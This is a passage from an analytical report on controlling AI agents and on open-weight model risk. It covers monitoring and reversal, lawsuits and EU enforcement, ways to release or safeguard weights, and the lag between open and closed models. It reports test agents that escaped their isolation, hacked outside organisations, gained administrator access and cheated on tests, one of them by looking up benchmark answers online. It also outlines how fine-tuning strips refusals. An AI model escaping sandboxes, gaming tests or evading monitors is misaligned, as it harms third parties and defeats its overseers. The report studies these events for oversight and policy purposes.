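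All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts. The two programming tasks also created a conflict between safety and business that many office jobs don't have. The results are still a reason for a company not to replace its 13 reviewers with agents that approve each other's refunds. An agent that only checks payees and can block a payment looks more promising.

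### Monitoring, reversal and shutdown

Monitoring lets agents work at full speed, but someone has to notice harm in time. Software can check every action, but it also raises false alarms. If a monitor catches 90% of the 400 harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it produces about 1,360 alerts a day, which take 68 hours to check at three minutes each.

A company can reverse entries in its own ledger and sometimes a bank transfer that has not settled, but it cannot undo a final payment or the exposure of customer data to a stranger who has read it. Holding payments for a few hours before releasing them gives the company more time to stop them. Shutting down an agent prevents further damage but does not repair earlier damage, and it can interrupt a task halfway, for instance after the agent has paid a refund but before it has recorded it. It also requires someone with authority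 to know that something is wrong.

In 2026, OpenAI was slow to learn what its own agents were doing. It was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Agents running on these models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had told them to do this, and most were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. Within days, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI linked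 the two the next day.

By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. One agent's written reasoning described the access to Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", so a monitor reading it at the time would have seen a sign of the problem. OpenAI has since put more computing power into monitoring of this kind. It also isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, wrote a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes both the warning in May and the discovery on 19 July.

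The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. One fictional target shared its name with a real company. Only one incident ended with the model recognising by itself that it had reached a live system and stopping, according to a law firm's analysis, Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. Anthropic temporarily halted training, as the OECD's *Anthropic AI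 Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

An ordinary business agent would probably do this far less often, because the tests called for hacking and OpenAI and Anthropic had left safeguards off to see what the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. The failure to detect it is harder to dismiss, because these developers had full access to their own models and logs, and a supplier running one invoice agent has much less access.

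### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Two pending cases in San Francisco Superior Court concern who is responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the earlier one in September. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

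LASST's claim against OpenAI, described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and the state's computer crime law. Section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The computer crime law requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly", and barring the autonomy defence does not prove that a company knew what its agents were doing. Section 1714.46 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which could be a problem for LASST because it does not run the systems the agents entered.

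California's attorney general sued in November on grounds that avoid some of these difficulties. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. It seeks an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That number supports the argument that the attack was foreseeable, but it doesn't measure how serious each episode was. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem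 every major developer faces.

The complaint and OpenAI's published timeline differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face informed the company. According to the timeline, OpenAI's own alert led to the discovery, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. The difference matters for judging how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

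### The EU's research exemption

In the European Union, the dispute is over whether the AI Act covers such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not placed on the market or put into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies to a test if the agent escapes. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, answered that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act already applies once an experimental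 agent starts operating in the real world.

The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the office considered the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing such a request or giving misleading answers is itself an offence that carries a fine. The office can therefore press for information, although a developer might argue that the exemption covers such requests too.

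Formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

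Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government, told MLex that the AI Office can at most impose fines and cannot keep a model off the European market. Article 93 of the Act seems to go further, since it lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But withdrawal would have little effect on a model that its developer never intended to release, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

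## What developers lose when they publish weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version for everyone. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better one, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts the two releases and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month.

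### One model, closed or open

A developer that has trained a model good enough to run the supplier's invoice agent can sell access to the model or publish its weights. That choice determines what the developer can do for as long as anyone uses the model.

| | If the model is closed | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider can check who its customers are and turn some away | Anyone can download the model |
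| Monitoring | The provider can log requests and search them for abuse | A host sees its own users, and nobody sees a copy on a private machine |
| Updating | The provider replaces the model for all users at once | Each holder decides whether to install the new version |
| Suspension | The provider can block an account | A host can block an account, but the user can move to another host or run a copy |
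| Withdrawal | The provider can shut the service down | A website can delete its copy, and all other copies keep working |

A provider may have these powers and still use them badly. OpenAI had all of them over its own agents but was slow to notice the intrusion at Hugging Face. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which Tse and colleagues point out can override a closed model's safeguards too. If a thief copied a closed model's weights, the developer would be about as powerless as if it had published them. But a developer that publishes weights is certain to lose these powers, and it has no list of who holds copies.

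### What passes to hosts and deployers

Websites that distribute models can ask for identification before a download. Companies that run open-weight models for others can log and filter requests, much as the provider of a closed model does. The supplier's own limits on refunds and payees still work.

These controls are patchy. Hosting platforms carry so many models that they have trouble finding the ones that break their rules. The original terms of use often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the result. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The licence may give Moonshot a claim against a company it can identify, but it is of little use against an anonymous user.

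A developer can also publish a filter with the weights, a separate program that screens requests and answers. Anyone who runs the model can switch the filter off, but it still helps deployers who want it and may stop people with little skill or determination.

### How safeguards come off

A little further training can remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues found that fine-tuning has repeatedly overcome the best available safety training within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. They write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that such models had almost no guardrails left when Tech Against Terrorism included them in a benchmark pilot.

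Removing the safeguards from a large model takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. Others can then download the altered copy and use it as they would any other model.

Safeguards can also weaken unintentionally. The supplier might fine-tune its model on ten years of polite letters to customers. The letters are harmless, but Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary, widely used training data eroded a model's safety training. Özcan and colleagues add that standard tests often miss the change. The supplier could therefore end up with an agent that writes better letters but is also more likely to follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. The supplier should retest the model after any fine-tuning, including for abilities and weaknesses that the fine-tuning wasn't meant to affect.

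### Why a fix does not reach every copy

Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026. In August the model drew scrutiny because it had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The weights were already public by then, so Moonshot could change only later versions.

A corrected version helps only if people who hold copies of the model hear about it, download it and check that it works with the rest of their software. A firm that has fine-tuned its copy must also repeat the fine-tuning on the new version. Many will put this off, and others may no longer maintain the products they built on the model. The users who worry the developer most, those who removed the safeguards on purpose, may never install the corrected version because they have no reason to want the safeguards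 back.

### Filtering the training data

A developer that cannot control a model after release has to do more beforehand. As of October 2025, few had reported doing so. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of widely downloaded models from ten leading developers. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and one reported testing deliberately altered versions. None mentioned training against tampering, staged release or ways to trace the model. Developers may have taken precautions they did not document.

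The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because fine-tuning cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out material related to biological threats before pretraining, the first stage of training. Their models withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

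The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave them a textbook or paper containing the answer. An agent with a search tool might find such a source itself. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity, and they leave open whether it can separate knowledge of how to attack computer systems from knowledge of how to defend them.

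Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while trying to preserve the model's ability to write ordinary code. The company wanted to avoid publishing weights that advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that data included.

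The released version solved 81% of the tasks and the uncut version 90.5%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. K3, the previous model, had solved only 33.3%. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by about 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Two things probably limited the effect of the cuts. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so the cuts came too late to affect what K3 had learned in pretraining. Hacking also relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, since someone who can find and repair a flaw has most of the skills needed to exploit it. The 81% figure describes the model as Moonshot released it, but someone could train a copy on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

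### Training against tampering

Some developers and researchers try to train models whose safeguards are hard to remove. One approach, unlearning, aims to delete dangerous knowledge that a model has already acquired. Inventors often report that such defences survive hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the longest that any has lasted, as far as Casper and colleagues know, is several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

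According to Tse and colleagues, unlearning seems to hide knowledge more than remove it, and a little further training on unrelated material can bring the knowledge back. They also describe attempts to confine chosen abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could leave out of the release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

Even thousands of training steps may be a low barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker would also need suitable training data, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

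### Testing altered versions

Others will alter a model once its weights are public, so a developer can alter it first and measure the result. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues adapted the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared the altered version with other open and closed models.

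Zhang (2026) summarises the biological results in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. On questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing the weights could add some biological capability, and published them.

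The result suggests that gpt-oss added little, because comparable models were already available for download. It also shows that downloadable models had come close to expert performance on this test, though answering questions is only part of what a dangerous project requires.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Most such research covers only fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways, such as by merging it with another. All testing also has a more basic limit. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang quotes him.

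### Releasing in stages

Before publishing the weights, a developer can give access to a few testers and then to paying customers. During these stages, it learns how people use the model and can still withdraw it. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its own service, and finally it published the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

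Other Chinese developers have also become more cautious. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to a limited set of domestic research institutions. DeepSeek adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

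Delaying the publication of weights is worthwhile if testers are likely enough to find a serious flaw. Suppose that waiting three months costs users $3 million in lost benefits, and that a serious flaw would do $100 million of damage if it were discovered only after publication. If the developer could fix any such flaw before publishing, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the chance of finding one in those three months was above 3%. With a closed model, the same flaw might do much less damage before the provider corrected it, so there would be less reason to wait. The developer rarely knows how likely testers are to find a flaw, but waiting leaves it free to decide later.

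However, staged release still ends with publishing the weights, which can't be undone, and testers may miss what millions of users later find. Engineers have proposed that developers instead keep part of the model on their own servers, tie the model to approved hardware, or encrypt it so that it runs only with the developer's help. All three would give up much of what makes open weights useful. This kind of encryption has also so far worked only on models with tens of millions of weights, and K3 has 2.8 trillion.

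### Tracing a model's origin

If a harmful model turns up online, investigators may want to know which published model it came from. A developer can hide an identifying mark, called a watermark, in the weights. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to infer whether one descends from the other, even if the developer left no watermark.

Ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compressing a model can make current watermarks undetectable, and a determined person can remove them. Comparing weights to trace a model's origin is practical for two models, but mapping a platform the size of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Models made by distillation or by merging several others are even harder to trace.

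Tse and colleagues value these methods because they make anonymous misuse harder. The methods can identify the base model behind a fraud, but identifying the fraudster takes other evidence, such as payment records.

### What everyone else gains

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model without relying on what its developer reports. Another team can repeat an experiment on the same weights years later, while a closed provider may change its model in the middle of a study. Some research also requires access to the weights, including interpretability, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. They also complain that some developers of open-weight models use legal terms that obstruct good-faith tests of the models' safeguards.

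Privacy matters most to organisations whose data cannot leave their premises. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes using open weights for classified or legally privileged material and for work that needs an audit trail. Privacy also matters to the supplier, though less, because its invoices contain its customers' bank details.

Users can also decide what their copy will do. In July 2026 Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to fight off an attacker after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Defenders and attackers may ask similar questions about malicious code, so a provider that refuses one will often refuse the other. Moonshot defends its own releases on related grounds, arguing that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get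 little attention.

Finally, a user of open weights does not depend on one company. Scientific American reported that three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity and it had stopped taking new subscribers. After Moonshot released the weights, other companies could run the model. An open-weight model can also remain available after its developer closes, and no one can raise the price of a copy that a firm runs on its own machines.

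Much of the industry thinks these benefits outweigh the loss of control. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open weights, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Amodei describes models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". But in a post for Anthropic, he writes that open-weight models are potentially riskier than closed ones because it is hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

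The programmer antirez replied that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks and that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory. The intrusion at Hugging Face gives his view some support, but it is less relevant to deliberate misuse, the danger that concerns Amodei.

### How much one release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what attackers can already do with search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and older models. If a new model only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere, withholding it hurts its users a lot and hardly hinders attackers. Judging a model by marginal risk also keeps critics from blaming its release for every harm that someone could do with it.

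How much a release adds depends on the baseline, as results from Moonshot's hacking test show. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. Compared with that model, K3.1 Pro adds nothing at 81%, while the version without the data cuts would have set a new high for open weights. Compared with K3, the best model Moonshot itself had published, the released version adds almost 48 points. A test score doesn't measure harm, but any measure of what a release adds would also depend on the baseline.

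Closed models are a doubtful baseline for deciding how strictly to treat open-weight releases. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. But a criminal who uses a closed model risks a refusal or a blocked account, and so cannot use all of its abilities. The provider can also tighten the safeguards later. An open-weight model that added little at release would then add more, because people could still use it to do what the closed model no longer allowed.

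Another objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose each new release raises the expected damage from misuse by 5% over the last, and a reviewer accepts each increase as minor. After ten releases the expected damage is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), though no reviewer approved an increase of that size. The UK's AI Security Institute, which put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder.

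Measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as the models available in a chosen year, would show how risk accumulates. But it would also count the risk added by the first nine developers against the tenth, whose restraint alone would change little. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for one developer's decision, but a poor guide to policy for a whole industry or country. Tse and colleagues accept part of this objection and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

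### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

A framework published in November 2026 is the most developed attempt at a rule for when to release model weights. It has four dimensions. The deployment environment covers where and under what oversight people run the model. Threat sources include malicious users, ordinary mistakes and faults in the model. Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible, and societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from that harm. A release crosses the framework's threshold when the first three together create more danger than society can absorb.

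Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach this threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. No provider filters requests or watches for abuse. Everyone also gets the weights at once, from casual users to well-funded teams, and a skilled team can pass an altered copy to people who could not have made it. The relevant capability is therefore the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by fine-tuning.

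Suppose a developer considers a score of 80 on a hacking test too dangerous. A closed model capable of 85 might be acceptable if its safeguards keep users from getting more than 60. If fine-tuning could add 15 points to an open-weight model, the developer would have to keep its score below 65 before release. Because that gain is hard to estimate, the developer has reason to leave a wider margin.

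The framework then sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish. In the yellow zone, the developer stages or restricts the release, for instance to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

The reasoning is sound, but the framework gives no numbers for open-weight models and relies on what Tse and colleagues call a holistic judgment. Two developers could apply it honestly to the same model and disagree. Z.AI also publishes open-weight models, and the framework presents the company's GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice.

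Open weights can increase societal resilience by giving defenders better tools, and Tse and colleagues allow that thresholds might rise over time as a result. They also write that the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society and too dangerous in another. But a developer that publishes weights cannot choose which societies receive them. If it later moves a model from the green zone to the red, it cannot withdraw the release, and everyone else has to deal with the problem.

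## How soon open models match closed ones

The benefit of withholding a model depends on how soon someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Other measures give lags of up to ten months.

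### How a capability spreads

A new capability usually appears first in a closed model. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not release the weights, but rivals learned from the preview that the approach worked. They could then draw on published research, train their own models along similar lines, or use distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

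A developer that wanted a better invoice agent could send 100,000 complaints to a stronger closed model and fine-tune its own model on the plans, tool calls and letters that came back. It would pay for the answers but not for the research and training behind them. DeepSeek used this method, called distillation, with its own models. Alongside R1, it published six smaller models made by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. But a distilled model learns only what the questions cover, and a closed model's provider can block suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning.

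Open-weight models also catch up for reasons other than distillation. *Kimi K3*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, attributes R1 to a Chinese laboratory moving to reasoning models faster than many American companies, and K3 to steady work on data, algorithms, architecture and tools.

Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough hardware can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price down. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because they make tasks that AI can already do cheaper while closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

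### Counting the days

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model's reaching a score and the first open-weight model's matching it. For a particular release, Raschka calculates

lag = D − T

where D is the day the weights became public and T is the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, which puts models from different years on one scale.

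| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag of the best open-weight model grows by one day each day until a better one comes out, so K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December. The average lag over time is therefore higher than the lag at release. If a new open-weight model came out every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would rise from 64 to 164 days between releases and average 114 days.

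The research organisation Epoch AI calculates an average of this kind from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. This test is lenient, since an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resamplings of the benchmark data. Under a stricter rule, closer to Raschka's, the open-weight model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, and the lag is six months.

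Extrapolating these figures is risky. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted that open-weight models would reach the frontier on the date in the title, but on that day Raschka found them 93 days behind.

### From R1 to K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek was already close to the frontier before R1. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on SemiAnalysis's composite of benchmarks, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. R1 followed a month later and applied the reasoning approach to an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

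Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems. But in July, K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and cost 40% less than Opus. K3 also came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

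K3 cost more per task than earlier open-weight models. Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost at $0.94, compared with $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That was close to the $1.04 for the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol and about half the $1.80 for Opus 4.8, also closed.

K3.1 Pro improved on K3 without a new base model. Moonshot AI instead put much more computing power into reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. When K3.1 Pro launched on Moonshot's service in October, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each got 53. No earlier model with open or promised weights had scored so well against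 the frontier.

Opus 5.5's lead over K3.1 Pro varied widely by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just below Opus 5.5's 66.4% and well above GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. On Program Bench, which tests writing whole programs, K3.1 Pro scored 31.5%, compared with 65% for Opus 5.5.

### Why tests and daily use disagree

Developers can train towards public benchmarks because anyone can study the questions. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively for public benchmarks, which would make its estimate of four months too low.

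The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. For long agent tasks, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's time horizons. Closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months in that fit, so the best closed model could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model could. If Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model at the time would have managed tasks of about seven hours.

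Arena's Agent Arena ranking scores models on real work instead of set tasks, using signs of success or failure in users' sessions with agents, such as confirmations that a task is done, complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but only 13th overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by 问舟 (2026) for the Chinese technology site IT之家. The twelve entries above it were all closed, though several may be versions of the same model. Over more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro did 5.1% better than the average model, compared with 0.9% for K3.

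Benchmarks don't reproduce how users change their minds, leave things out and notice when an answer is hard to read. A firm choosing a model for its invoice agent should therefore give Agent Arena's result more weight than the Intelligence Index, and its own trial more weight than either.

### Chinese developers on the gap

Some developers of open models have doubted that the gap with closed models is narrowing. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the gap appeared to be widening. It also acknowledged that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.AI, told a conference in Beijing the following month that the gap might be growing. Both statements came before Moonshot released K3, but Moonshot also concedes that K3 trails closed models in conversational polish.

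They could be right even if the lag in months has stayed the same. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the more recent pace that Faisal reported, the same lag makes the ratio 2.3. Users of open-weight models would then be further behind in what they could do.

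Scores since April fit this mixed picture. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) puts the best open-weight models six points below GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index that month. K3.1 Pro launched three points below the leader in October. By early December, after new closed releases, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). These differences are only roughly comparable because Artificial Analysis revised the index in the meantime, but they suggest that a gap measured on the day of an open release will look unusually small.

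Closed developers may also have an advantage that benchmarks do not yet capture. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could apply reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. Open-model developers do not see most of that feedback when users run private copies.

### How fast the cost falls

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 3.6-fold over six months and 13-fold over a year. At that rate, if a batch of complaints costs the supplier $1,000 to process today, the same quality of work would cost about $277 in six months and $77 in a year.

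The cost falls fastest when a capability is new. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of reaching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, which would bring the $1,000 down to about $115 in six months. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year, which would bring $1,000 down to about $461 in the same time. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors arrive.

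These figures cover only the cost of reaching a given score, not the full cost of finished work. Suppose handling each complaint costs $0.40 in model fees and $2 in a clerk's time. If the fees fall 3.6-fold, the total drops from $2.40 to $2.11, or 12%. List prices have also fallen more slowly. By Mozilla's count, the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or about threefold a year. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6.

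Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear because closed models are getting cheaper too. In Epoch AI's most striking example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, and both models were OpenAI's. The argument is sound when applied to competition for customers but less reassuring about misuse, because a person who wants a model without refusals will not switch to a closed one to save money.

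### Who can run the largest models

K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes at the usual precision of two bytes each. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces that to 1.4 terabytes but loses some accuracy. The model uses only about 104 billion weights for each token, but it uses different ones for different tokens, so it needs nearly all of them in fast memory to run at a useful speed. A graphics card with 32 gigabytes, large for a home computer, would hold about a fortieth of the compressed model. Storing the weights would take 18 data-centre chips of 80 gigabytes each, and the text the agent is working on would need additional memory.

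The published weights are therefore useful mainly to companies, governments, universities and well-funded criminals. Everyone else can rent access from a host. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. But smaller models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models.

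A capability can thus reach a well-equipped laboratory in about three months and a home computer in about a year. The top open-weight models have also grown, from one trillion weights in Moonshot's K2 series to 2.8 trillion in K3, which tends to widen the gap between those two times.

### Downloads, traffic and use at work

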